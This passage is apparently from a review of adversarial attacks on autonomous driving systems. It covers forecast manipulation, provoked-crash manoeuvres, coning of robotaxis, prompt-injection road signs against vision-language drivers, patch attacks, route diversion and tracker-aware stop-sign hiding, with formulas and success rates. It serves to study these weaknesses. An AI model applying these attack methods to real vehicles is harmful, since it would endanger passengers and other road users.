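Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for such paths. To fake a lane change to the left, the attacker needs a forecast that errs to the left, so the team measured the error in a chosen direction:

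$$D=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}(p_k-s_k)^{\top}r_k$$

Here *L* is the number of future time steps, *p<sub>k</sub>* is the forecast position of the attacker's car at step *k*, *s<sub>k</sub>* is the position the car reaches, and *r<sub>k</sub>* is an arrow of length one in the direction the attacker wants. *D* is the average forecast error in that direction, in metres.

The attacker's path had to stay within 1 metre of a normal one, with speeds and accelerations typical of recorded traffic. Across three models and three collections of recorded drives, the attack raised the average forecasting error by 167%. In 62% of attacks, the forecast deviated in the chosen direction by an average of more than 1.85 metres, or half a lane's width, which the team considered enough to change the car's decision.

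Those figures are for a single forecast, but a car makes new forecasts continually. In tests on one of the collections, the share of attacks above that threshold fell from 54% for a single forecast to 22% when the attacker tried to mislead every forecast for three seconds.

In one three-second example, the attacker's car drove straight beside the target, shifting by no more than half a metre. The forecast moved left by an average of 1.27 metres, which looked like a lane change into the target's path. Under Apollo's planning rules, the target would try to brake at 12 metres per second squared, harder than ordinary tyres allow. The team reproduced the attack on Apollo 6.0 in a simulator.

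Some of these paths may be impossible to drive. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) points out that Zhang and colleagues took their limits from recorded data, in which some cars appear to accelerate at over 20 metres per second squared, twice what a top sports car can manage. These errors arise because the data give each car's position only twice a second. When the AdvDO team repeated the older attack, 9% to 14% of its paths required impossibly tight turns. With corrected limits, the attack lost almost all its effect. On one model, the average error was 1.88 metres with the attack and 1.83 metres without it.

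Cao and colleagues then searched over steering and acceleration instead of positions, and looked for the lowest value of

$$\mathcal{L}=\ell_{\text{goal}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{collision}}+\beta\,\ell_{\text{change}}+\gamma\,\ell_{\text{motion}}$$

The first term falls as the forecast moves further in the direction the attacker wants. The others penalise collisions, departures from the original path and movements a real car could not make, with weights *α*, *β* and *γ*. This attack raised the same model's average error to 3.39 metres without exceeding the turning limit. Realistic paths can therefore mislead these models, although the older search did not find them.

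To see whether the errors affected driving, the team connected the prediction model to two planners and ran 150 recorded scenes:

| Planner | Follows one 6-second plan | Makes a new plan every half second |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 26 collisions | 12 collisions |
| Path optimiser | 10 collisions, 43 departures from the road | 7 collisions, 23 departures from the road |

Frequent replanning clearly helped, because a new forecast can correct an old one. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and could not react, so some of the remaining collisions might not happen in real traffic. In one case the attack made the car stop and the vehicle behind ran into it, but a real driver might have braked. The attacker also had full knowledge of the model and knew in advance where every other vehicle would go.

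The more recent *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) needs only a yes-or-no answer to whether the forecast is wrong in the way the attacker wants. It starts with a path that fools the model and moves that path back towards the normal one for as long as the answer stays "yes". Attacks meant to fake a manoeuvre, such as a turn, succeeded 41% to 81% of the time, with changes to the path of less than 0.45 metres.

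The search still needs the model's forecast for every path it tries, and a passing driver can't see another car's forecasts. An attacker would therefore need a copy of the model or a good substitute. The method also sets no physical limits and assumes that a path close to a normal one will be realistic. With positions recorded every half second, moving just one of them by 0.45 metres implies an extra acceleration of 3.6 metres per second squared, equivalent to a sharp swerve or firm braking.

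*Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) raises a different objection, that an altered path can amount to a different manoeuvre. If the attacker's car really starts to swerve left, a forecast that it will go left is correct. The paper instead proposes an attack in which the attacker's car hits the target after the target has forecast no collision. The forecast is then clearly wrong, but the attacker has to take part in the crash.

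### Manoeuvres that provoke a crash

An attacker who wants to stay out of the crash has to make the target hit something else. *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) trained a simulated driver to do this by rewarding it for crashes that were the target's fault and penalizing it for crashes that were its own fault.

Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, built a search tool called Acero on the same principle. The attacking car must obey traffic signals, stay on the correct side of the road, keep a safe distance and avoid collisions. Acero tries different steering, throttle and brake commands, and favours those that bring the target closer to breaking a safety rule. For rules about collisions, it measures the remaining margin as

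$$\text{time to collision}=\frac{\text{distance to the object}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

In one attack, the attacker braked in front of a virtual car that openpilot was driving, then sped up and turned right. The attacker's car had hidden the bend ahead for about a second. Because openpilot kept few past images, it drove straight on, over the pavement and into a wall. Song and colleagues argue that a human driver would have seen the bend earlier and remembered it.

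The target broke a safety rule in 341 of 7,000 tests in the simulator CARLA. openpilot 0.8.6 did so in 219 of 2,000 tests (11%), and Autoware 1.14 in 122 of 5,000 (2.4%). The two systems were tested against different rules, so these rates don't show which is safer. Nearly three-quarters of the violations ended in a collision.

In most of these attacks, the planner had incomplete or wrong information. Song and colleagues sorted the attacks into 28 groups and traced 13 to a blocked view and 10 to perception errors, which they took to include wrong forecasts. Only five came from planning, and three of those involved a misconfigured setting in Autoware. In the example they describe, correcting the setting prevented the crash.

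The attacks were also fragile. When the team added random errors of up to 5% to the attacker's commands, only about a quarter of attempts still worked. No single path caused a crash in both systems. An attacker on a real road would rarely find the same arrangement of traffic twice, but a failed attempt might look like ordinary bad driving and have few consequences for the attacker.

A collision in such a test doesn't necessarily reveal a fault in the software. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) criticises most tools of this kind for counting every collision, including those that no reasonable response could have prevented. The hidden bend is more convincing evidence of a fault than a collision with a car that cut in so suddenly that any driver would have hit it.

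In *Finding Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicle Stacks to Physical Adversaries* (2025), Celik, Ukkusuri and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, developers weren't testing for hostile manoeuvres or for people putting cones on a car's bonnet. Companies don't publish all their tests, so outsiders can't be sure. People had already been putting cones on robotaxis for nearly two years by then.

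### Traffic cones and robotaxis

In July 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel protested against the expansion of the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise by placing traffic cones on the bonnets of empty cars, which disabled them. The group encouraged others to do the same, writing, "All you need is a cone and an empty AV" (Stumpf, 2023, *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones*). Waymo replied that the group misunderstood how its cars worked, called the protest vandalism, and said it would report any unsafe interference to the police.

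Cuthbertson, in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs*, explains that the software treats the cone as a construction hazard that it must not pass. If so, the car perceives the cone correctly and stays put. The cone may instead block a sensor, which would make coning a crude attack on perception.

Coning can reasonably be called an adversarial attack, because protesters use their knowledge of how the car behaves to make its software do what they want. They know that the car will stop and that nobody is inside to remove the cone, whereas a human driver could get out and move it with little delay. Coning is still hard to classify. Nobody optimises a pattern against a model or practises on a surrogate, and the cone is an ordinary one, unlike the reshaped cone that camera and lidar models failed to detect. It also isn't semantic denial of service in the strict sense that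 Wan and colleagues use, because the cone really is in the way.

It is also one of the few attacks known to work on commercial driverless cars in use. Anyone can learn it from a video, and it requires no access to the car's software. Its effect is modest, however, since it holds an empty car in place and may block traffic.

Vandalism such as slashing a tyre can stop a car whatever its software does, whereas a cone works only if the software responds to it in a particular way. The same person may do both. In August 2025, San Francisco prosecutors charged a man with four counts of vandalism, according to CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco*. They alleged that he jumped onto one Waymo and put a cone on its sensors. In other incidents, he allegedly damaged tyres, a mirror and a roof sensor, and caved in the windscreen of a car with a passenger inside.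 Only placing the cone could count as misdirection.

A case in Denver combines obstruction with misdirection. Since Waymo began service there in September 2026, a man has repeatedly stopped his Toyota in front of its cars, put cones around them and thrown eggs. Waymo has recorded about 30 incidents. The eggs don't affect the planner and the Toyota would block any driver, but the cones mislead the planner. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* reports that the man sometimes left the cones in place, with the car still trapped. People in Phoenix used similar tactics in 2021.

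Denver prosecutors at first declined to bring charges and called the case a civil matter because the eggs had caused no damage. They later began collecting evidence of possible damage, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*. Stumpf reported in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* on 3 December 2026 that officials were still investigating whether the man had committed a crime. Waymo says it had to take cars out of service and pay for cleaning. Prosecutors who look only for physical damage may overlook the main harm from this kind of attack, which is lost time.

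### The cost of a bolder planner

Developers could make cars harder to block by making them less cautious. If Apollo's buffer were 0.2 metres instead of 0.4, the car would fit between the boxes in the 2.7-metre lane. But it could also pass within 0.2 metres of a parked car whose door might open. Wan and colleagues suggest adjusting the buffer to the car's speed, since a slow car needs less room. They add that this is hard to design because the right distance also depends on the vehicle and the road.

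Some fixes avoid this dilemma. Developers can correct a programming bug or a wrong setting without making the car less cautious, and they can teach it not to wait for a parked bicycle to go first.

Protecting the prediction model has drawbacks in ordinary traffic. Zhang and colleagues retrained their models on altered paths and smoothed out sudden movements, which reduced the forecasting error under attack by 26% but raised the normal error by 11%. In the false lane change, the required braking fell from 12 to 6 metres per second squared, which is still hard braking. They also built a detector that caught 88% of adversarial paths but wrongly flagged 27% of normal ones. If one path in 10,000 were an attack, that would mean about 2,700 false alarms for each attack.

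Even without an attacker, robotaxis are sometimes too cautious and sometimes too bold. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at junctions and blocked streets, according to The Independent's *Lyft and Uber drivers protest Waymo robotaxis as California considers further regulations*. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that on 6 November 2026, on a motorway near the city, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic so that officers could clear debris, and officers had to block its path. A bolder planner might have coped better with the power cut, but it could have made the second incident worse.

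A company can also leave the planner cautious and free blocked cars faster. Remote staff can look through a car's cameras and tell it to proceed, though this doesn't always work. When cones blocked the Waymo in the video that Wan and colleagues cite, the car requested remote help twice, which made things worse. A roadside team eventually had to come.

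## Attacks on end-to-end and language-model drivers

The needless stops that PlanFuzz found came mostly from hand-written rules. An end-to-end driving model instead learns its behaviour from recorded or simulated drives, so developers have few such rules to read and correct.

An end-to-end model may also lack a separate tracker. In the early stop-sign tests, the tracker was a large part of why the car still stopped. Whether an end-to-end model would still respond to a sign from earlier images depends on how many past images it uses and what it has learned to do with them.

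Frequent replanning still offers some protection, but errors can build up as the car moves between plans. Zeng and colleagues disrupted SimLingo's simulated drives by altering only one camera frame in ten.

Some newer models also handle language. A vision-language model takes images and text and replies in text, while a vision-language-action model also outputs a path or controls. Developers hope these models' general knowledge will help in rare situations. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead. Even if the lanes are clear, a language model can recognise the danger and prompt the car to turn round or take another route.

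*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) argues that combining vision and language creates a complex target, because a corrupted image can distort the model's understanding of the scene and therefore its driving. Combining the two also lets attackers try a new method, writing instructions for the car on a sign.

### Signs that give orders

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a language model is only supposed to examine. Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues wrote instructions on images and got GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts pictures, to switch to the attacker's task in 15.8% of cases (*Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, 2024). The attack worked only on models that were good at reading text and following instructions, so improving those skills may make a model easier to hijack.

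Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, applied the idea to vehicles. In one of their examples, a car is waiting while pedestrians cross. A sign with the word "Proceed" had no effect in one colour scheme but made the model drive on in another. The team therefore chose the wording and the appearance in two stages:

1. A second language model suggests short commands. The team adds each one to several road images in plain lettering and records how often the target model obeys. The second model uses these results to suggest better commands, and the suggestions form a small dictionary.
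2. A search program tries combinations of phrase, letter colour and background colour. It keeps the most successful ones and concentrates on similar combinations in the next round.

The second stage looks for the sign that works on the most images:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi\in D\times\Theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[f\big(q,\,g(I_i,\pi)\big)=y_i\Big]$$

Here *π* is a sign, consisting of a phrase from the dictionary *D* and an appearance from the range *Θ*, and *π*\* is the best one found. The function *g* adds the sign to image *I<sub>i</sub>*, and *f* is the model's answer to the question *q* about what the car should do. The term in square brackets is 1 if that answer is *y<sub>i</sub>*, the command the attacker wants, and 0 otherwise.

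The attacker must be able to query the model before the attack but doesn't need its weights (black-box access). The attacker must also know the standing instructions that the vehicle's software gives the model.

For the driving tests, the team used DriveLM, a published method that takes a model through a series of questions about the scene before it chooses an action. They put these questions to two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, openly available InternVL2.5. On the images used to design the signs, the attack succeeded 81.8% of the time with GPT-4o and about 55% with InternVL. The table gives the results for new road images and for a small robotic car:

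| Test | Model | Attacker's command without a sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| New road images | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| New road images | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic car, sign on the vehicle ahead | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robotic car, sign on the vehicle ahead | InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign to the side | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robotic car, sign to the side | InternVL | 17.4% | 42.1% |

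InternVL often gave the attacker's command even without a sign, so on the road images the sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes without a sign but was much more likely to follow one. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to its better ability to read text, which fits the finding by Kimura and colleagues.

When the aim was to make GPT-4o drive on, a sign with a random phrase from the dictionary in optimised colours worked 58% of the time, and the dictionary's phrases in plain colours worked 66%. Choosing the phrase and colours together raised the success rate to 84%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also fooled the model, so an attacker could pick a language that few passers-by can read.

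In the robotic-car test, a second small robot blocked the way and the correct command was to stop. The team printed the signs and photographed them through the car's camera in different positions and lighting. In one case, GPT-4o's response mentioned the risk of a collision but then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to move forward. The response described the scene correctly but gave the sign more weight than the danger, so this was neither a hiding attack nor an appearing attack.

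A car can't ignore text, because it has to obey temporary signs, including those held by road workers. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the software must judge whether an instruction is appropriate in the situation.

These results are weak evidence about cars in use, because the driving figures count wrong answers to separate images and the tests did not include models trained specifically for driving. The only test in which a sign had to keep misleading the model as the vehicle moved was a simulated drone landing, where the sign diverted the drone to an unsafe roof in 92% of runs.

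### Typing errors that move the car

A model trained for driving may treat commands differently. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, two vision-language-action models from the chip company NVIDIA. Each model outputs a written explanation and a path. The team changed only the text that the models receive alongside the camera images. Both models largely ignored malicious instructions that were spelled correctly.

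Text errors that kept the intended meaning did much more damage. The team randomly changed capital letters, scrambled words and swapped characters. In 50 simulated drives per model, these errors pushed the car significantly further off course in 72% of runs with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with Alpamayo 1.5. The team did not search for especially harmful errors during the drives. A simple program that tidied the text before it reached the model greatly reduced the effect.

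An attacker would need a way to corrupt that text, perhaps through a faulty speech interface. The study shows that an attack that succeeds against a general chat model may not work on a model trained for driving. It did not test signs, so it doesn't show whether the Alpamayo models would ignore one like those in *CHAI*.

### Misleading a model without words

Printed patches can also mislead language models without containing any readable text. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Cascading Adversarial Disruption (CAD). CAD starts with a wrong driving action and uses an auxiliary model, GPT-4o, to write a false account of the scene that would justify it, such as a green light where the light is red. It then searches for changes to the image that move a computer's representation of its meaning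 closer to the false account.

This is possible because of CLIP, a public model that turns both images and sentences into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for a picture and a sentence that match. The attacker uses CLIP as a surrogate and looks for the change *δ* that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta)=\alpha\Big[1-S\big(E_v(x+\delta),E_t(\hat{y})\big)\Big]+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{risk}}(\delta)+\gamma\,S\big(E_v(x+\delta),E_v(x)\big)$$

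Here *x* is the original image and *ŷ* is the false account. *E<sub>v</sub>* and *E<sub>t</sub>* are CLIP's image and text embeddings, and *S* measures the similarity between two embeddings. The first term rewards a match with the false account. The second falls when CLIP's classification of the scene as safe or unsafe flips, and the third falls as the image moves away from its original meaning. *α*, *β* and *γ* weight the terms. The attacker never queries the target, so the attack depends entirely on transfer from CLIP to the target.

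The physical tests used two small research robots, a JetBot and a LIMO, on a hand-built track. Dolphins, a vision-language model trained for driving, chose commands such as "turn left", and a second language model converted them into wheel speeds and steering angles. The team put printed patches on a model stop sign and on another robot that served as an obstacle. Without patches, the robots completed 13 of 18 runs (72.22%) without a collision. With patches, they completed 2 of 18 (11.11%). The paper's abstract reports this drop of 61.11 percentage points for "AD vehicles" (autonomous driving vehicles).

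The drop is large, but the robots failed more than a quarter of their runs even without an attack. Wang and colleagues also did not test a plain patch of the same size, which would have shown how much of the effect came from covering part of the sign or the obstacle.

Their simulator results were much weaker. They altered the camera images of LMDrive, a driving agent built on a language model, every 50 frames. Its average route completion fell from 59.3% to 54.6%, a drop smaller than the variation between repeated runs without an attack. Its overall driving score, which also counts collisions and traffic violations, fell more clearly, from 49.3 to 40.0. The patches in the physical test may have had a larger effect because they stayed in view, but the robots' simpler driving system could also explain the difference.

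In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) used versions of CLIP to design patches that would make a model report a stop sign as the main influence on the car's next decision. Across 12 general-purpose models, the patches succeeded in 10.9% to 40.3% of road images, with GPT-4o the most vulnerable. The researchers left out models trained for driving, which they considered too narrow to be representative. They tested the patches digitally and measured what the models reported, so the results don't show how often a car would brake.

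A patch and a change across the whole image can also affect an end-to-end planner very differently. In *Off the Rails*, patches lowered the driving score of the GTRS-Dense planner by at most 3.3%, but digital changes to the image badly degraded its performance. The paper attributes the patches' small effect to the limits of a single reusable patch and warns against treating it as evidence of general robustness.

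### Following the wrong car

Most of these attacks try to cause a crash or a sudden stop. JackZebra, the attack described in *Beyond Crash*, instead diverts a car to a destination the attacker has chosen, while the car keeps driving normally. The attacker drives in front of the car with a display on the back of their own vehicle.

The attacker first prepares a set of patches, each designed to make the target steer by a different amount. The search for each patch also looks for the conditions that would most weaken it:

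$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{\delta_b,\,\delta_s}\ \mathcal{L}\Big(y^{*},\,f\big(V(\delta,\delta_b),\,S+\delta_s\big)\Big)$$

Here *δ* is the patch, and *V* is the camera image with the patch in it and its background altered by *δ<sub>b</sub>*. *S* is the car's other inputs, such as navigation signals, which change by *δ<sub>s</sub>*. The loss *L* measures how far the path planned by the model *f* is from *y*\*, the path the attacker wants. This search optimizes the patch for the worst conditions it can find, unlike expectation over transformation, which finds a pattern that works well on average.

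On the road, the attack works as a feedback loop:

1. A rear-facing camera on the lead vehicle measures where the target is and which way it is heading.
2. Software compares this with the attacker's route and calculates how the target should steer to stay on it.
3. The display shows the patch designed for the closest steering response.
4. The camera observes what the target does, and the cycle repeats.

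If a patch has too little effect, the attacker can make the next one stronger, so no single patch has to work perfectly. At red lights, the lead vehicle switches off the display and lets the target stop as usual.

The team tested the attack in the simulator CARLA on 39 pairs of routes, each made up of the target's intended route and a different one chosen by the attacker. The targets were two driving agents: SimLingo, which includes a language model, and TCP, which doesn't. Each reached the attacker's destination on 34 of the 39 pairs:

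| Junctions on the attacker's route | SimLingo | TCP |
|---|---|---|
| One | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Two | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Three | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

The identical totals suggest that the language component made little difference here. SimLingo steered in the intended direction after only 73% of patch changes, but the feedback helped the attacker bring it to the chosen destination on 87% of the routes. Some attacks failed when traffic lights or other vehicles separated the two cars, and others failed on narrow roads or when the simulator crashed. In a separate test on one route, the attack worked fully in 11 of 14 combinations of weather and light. It failed twice in heavy rain, which blurred the patch, and once when glare from a low sun changed the patch's colours.

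The diverted car ran no red lights, but it broke the rules at two of five stop signs, where it stopped behind the lead vehicle and then followed it through without stopping again. The team reports no runs with a blank display, so it is unclear how much of the diversion came from the patches rather than from a tendency to follow the car in front.

The main results assume gray-box access, in which the attacker has the model's weights or a similar model. The paper suggests that an attacker could get the weights after identifying the car's make and model. This is plausible for openpilot but much harder for a car with closed software. The black-box test covered only four routes and other versions of TCP.

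The physical test was much simpler than the simulated one. The target, a small hobby vehicle called a Donkey Car, sent its camera images over Wi-Fi to a server running the TCP driving model. Another small car drove ahead of it, showing the patch on a phone. In two indoor settings, the target's average steering changed from nearly straight to about 20 degrees left or 10 to 13 degrees right, depending on the patch. The test confirmed that a displayed patch can steer a real camera-driven vehicle, but it did not reproduce a route diversion, because there were no junctions and the target was instructed only to go straight.

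### What companies have disclosed

Waymo now uses a language model as part of its driving system. According to the company's 2025 account, one component combines camera, lidar and radar data to react quickly, and another, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. Both send their output to the part that predicts how other road users will move and generates the car's path. The full models are too large to run in a vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller models to imitate them (distillation) and runs those in its cars.

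Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the vision-language model's outputs as "hints", because such models are too slow for real-time control and judge space poorly on their own. A separate onboard AI layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. In Axios's *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems creates risks because even the best AI models still make things up. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, but under its design, a sign that fools the language model would not directly control the car.

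NVIDIA sells driving software called DRIVE AV, which debuted in the Mercedes-Benz CLA as a driver-assistance system. An end-to-end model does the core driving, while a conventional perception and planning system runs in parallel as a safeguard. NVIDIA's product page describes Alpamayo as deployed on the end-to-end side, but its *LLM Info* describes the published Alpamayo models as "cloud-side teacher models" that developers can distil into smaller ones for cars. A car that uses Alpamayo therefore probably runs a distilled version.

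Anyone can download the weights of NVIDIA's 34-billion-parameter teacher model, *Alpamayo 2 Super*, and companies can put distilled versions in commercial products without asking NVIDIA's permission. By contrast, Tesla keeps its Full Self-Driving software completely closed, according to Electrek. Among systems already on ordinary roads, openpilot is the clearest example of a published end-to-end model.

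Open teacher models could help attackers meet the third premise, because they are natural surrogates for the smaller models trained from them. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that language models shared more weaknesses after being trained on one model's outputs. It is an open question whether distilling a driving model has the same effect. Teymoorianfard and colleagues tested the published models rather than a version in a car.

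NVIDIA also presents the models' written explanations as a way to audit their decisions. In the tests with corrupted text, however, changes in the explanation were only weakly related to changes in the path, so an auditor could read a sensible explanation for a badly wrong path.

### What an independent check would catch

The argument that these designs are more exposed to attack is strongest for written commands, because a conventional stop-sign detector cannot obey a sentence. JackZebra adds a new aim by controlling where the car goes without making it crash. However, every physical test described here used a small robot or hobby car, and none included an independent safety system like those Waymo and NVIDIA describe. There is no evidence so far that a sign like those in *CHAI* can command a production car.

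An independent check should help most when the attacker wants a collision. If a sign causes a language model to drive on while people are crossing, the lidar and radar still detect them, and the validation layer should reject the path. Waymo's two accounts include no results for deliberate attacks, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how reliably the layer would do this under attack.

The same check might miss an attack that diverts the car from its route. A car that turns left instead of going straight may do so without breaking a traffic law or coming close to hitting anything, so its path could pass every safety test. To detect the attack, the software would also have to compare the car's movements with its planned route and flag repeated departures.

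As with sensor fusion, a second system that can brake the car on its own makes collisions harder to cause but needless stops easier.

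## When a fooled model changes what the car does

The argument's fourth premise is that the model's error changes the manoeuvre. In a modular car, a detector's error has to get past the tracker while the car can still respond. An end-to-end model may have no tracker, but other software often adjusts its output before it reaches the wheels. An attack's success can therefore depend on ordinary engineering choices, such as how long the tracker keeps an object in memory and how hard the car brakes.

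### How a tracker creates and deletes objects

A typical tracker repeats three steps for every camera frame:

1. Predict where each object on its list should now appear, given the object's last position and velocity. The usual tool is a Kalman filter, which weighs predictions against new measurements according to how reliable each is.
2. Match the detector's new boxes to these predictions, usually by how much they overlap.
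3. Correct the position and velocity of each matched object.

Two thresholds limit the effect of detector errors. The tracker adds an object to its list only after the detector has found it in *H* frames in a row, and deletes the object only after *R* frames in a row without a match. To erase a stop sign that is already on the list, an attacker needs *R* consecutive misses. If the detector misses the sign with probability *q* in each frame, and the misses are independent, then

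$$P(R\text{ misses in a row})=q^{R}$$

With a 90% chance of a miss per frame, six misses in a row have a probability of 0.53, and forty have a probability of 0.015. The thresholds in use vary widely:

| Source of the setting | *H* | *R* | Chance of *R* misses in a row, *q* = 0.90 | Same, *q* = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware.AI | 3 | 5 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Apollo | 4 | 6 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| A 2018 research tracker | 4 | 40 | 0.015 | 0.45 |
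| Recommended values at 30 frames per second | 6 | 60 | 0.002 | 0.30 |

These chances are for one particular run of frames. A run of misses is more likely during a longer approach because it can start at more points. At 20 frames per second, a 90% miss rate gives a 97% chance of six misses in a row within one second, but only about a 4% chance of forty in a row within three seconds.

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, used the recommended values in the last row. They concluded that a hiding attack would need to fool the detector more than 98% of the time, which no published attack had achieved. They also noted that real systems usually have lower thresholds, which make attacks easier.

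An attack that hides a sign can be far less reliable if it starts working before the tracker has confirmed the sign. If the detector finds the sign in only 10% of frames, the chance of getting the four detections in a row needed for confirmation is one in 10,000. On a car with spatial memorization, which keeps a detected sign in memory, an attack that starts after confirmation does not work.

### Where on the approach a miss matters

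A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* stops in a distance of

$$d=\frac{v^{2}}{2a}$$

| Speed | Hard braking, 6.0 m/s² | Gentler braking, 3.4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m |

At 35 mph, a car needs 20 metres to stop, even when it brakes hard. If the detector first finds the stop sign at 15 metres, the car will cross the stop line. A few misses at 15 metres are unlikely to matter if the tracker confirmed the sign at 30 metres, because the car is already slowing.

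Distant misses also matter little. Many detectors rarely find an ordinary sign beyond 40 metres, so hiding it there has little effect. An early miss also does no harm if the tracker confirms the sign by 20 metres. For a car that brakes hard from 35 mph, the attack has to work between roughly 40 and 20 metres, which the car covers in 1.3 seconds, or about 26 frames at 20 frames per second.

### Real signs and a simulated car

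In a 2023 study, Wang and colleagues printed full-size stop signs altered to fool detectors and filmed them from the driving lane on sunny days, at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They divided the approach into nine distance bands and measured how often each detector found the sign in each band, using at least 400 frames for each measurement.

They then drove a virtual car towards a stop sign in the SVL simulator. The simulator supplied the sign's true position, and the team's software randomly dropped it from some frames to match the detection rate measured on the road. The remaining detections went to a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Apollo and speed control from openpilot. The team made ten runs at each of three speeds.

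They tested three published attacks: the 2017 sticker method RP2 and two later patch methods, SIB and FTE. Averaged over all distances, RP2 fooled YOLO v2 71.2% of the time. SIB and FTE each fooled YOLO v3 about 53% of the time, and FTE fooled YOLO v5 41% of the time. SIB had almost no effect on Faster R-CNN. None of these attacks made the car cross the stop line in any setting where it stopped for an unaltered sign, because the tracker had always confirmed the sign before the car reached its braking distance. At 30 mph, for example, the car needed 15 metres to stop, and YOLO v3 still detected the sign altered with SIB in 90% of frames between 20 and 15 metres.

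The 71.2% figure also makes RP2 look stronger than it was, because much of its apparent success came from the detector's short range. The figure is a plain average over the nine bands, and in the five bands beyond 20 metres YOLO v2 didn't find the unaltered sign either. In the four nearer bands, it missed the attacked sign in 35% of frames on average and the unaltered one in 24%. Between 20 and 10 metres, it found the attacked sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

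### Redesigning the attack around the car

The team then redesigned RP2 and FTE with a method they call SysAdv, which makes two changes to the search for a pattern. One concerns the sign's size in the image. For a sign of width *L* at distance *D*, seen through a lens of focal length *f*, the size is

$$s=\frac{fL}{D}$$

A car at constant speed spends most of its approach far from the sign, where the sign looks small. The share of frames in which the sign has size *s* is therefore

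$$p(s)\propto\frac{1}{s^{2}}$$

Earlier attacks gave equal weight to every size at which a sign could appear in the camera image. As a car goes from 40 metres away to 20, the sign might grow from 20 pixels to 40, and from 20 metres to 10 it would grow from 40 pixels to 80. The nearer stretch covers twice as many pixel sizes, so equal weighting gives it twice as much of the search, although a car at a steady speed crosses it in half the time. SysAdv weights each size by how often it appears in the camera image.

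The other change limits the search to distances where a miss can affect the outcome, from the braking distance to the farthest point at which the detector finds an ordinary sign. A narrower range also makes the pattern easier to design. In a separate simulation, an RP2 pattern designed for all sizes hid the sign in only 1% of frames between 20 and 15 metres, compared with 81% for one designed only for small sizes.

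The results for FTE against YOLO v5 show the effect. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector found the sign:

| Distance | Unaltered sign | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–40 m | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 30–35 m | 52% | 4% | 0% |
| 25–30 m | 89% | 48% | 0.3% |
| 20–25 m | 99% | 88% | 7% |
| 15–20 m | 100% | 99.7% | 53% |
| 10–15 m | 100% | 100% | 96% |

At 35 mph, the car needs about 20 metres to stop. With the original attack, the detector finds the sign in most frames just before that point, so the tracker confirms it in time. With the redesigned attack, the detector almost never finds the sign until it is too late to stop. At 25 mph, the car needs only 10 metres, and by that distance the detector easily finds the sign even with the redesigned attack.

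The violation rates follow the same pattern. In every setting below, the original attack caused no violations:

| Redesigned attack | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 100% | left out | left out |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 40% | 100% | left out |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The team left out settings in which the car did not reliably stop for an unaltered sign. The 10% result needed an extra adjustment that favours smoother patterns; without it, the rate was zero. Together, the size weighting and the limited range raised violations by about 70 percentage points on average, compared with 20 points for the size weighting alone and 28 for the limited range alone.

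Knowing how the car brakes and tracks objects turned a failed attack into a working one. The redesigned FTE patch fooled YOLO v5 62% of the time overall, less often than the original RP2 fooled YOLO v2, yet it caused violations in up to 100% of runs while RP2 caused none. Component-level scores therefore don't reliably show which attack is more dangerous. The attacker still needed the detector's weights, but only rough figures for speed, braking and detection range, and not the tracker's exact settings.

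### How much the 2023 result depends on its method

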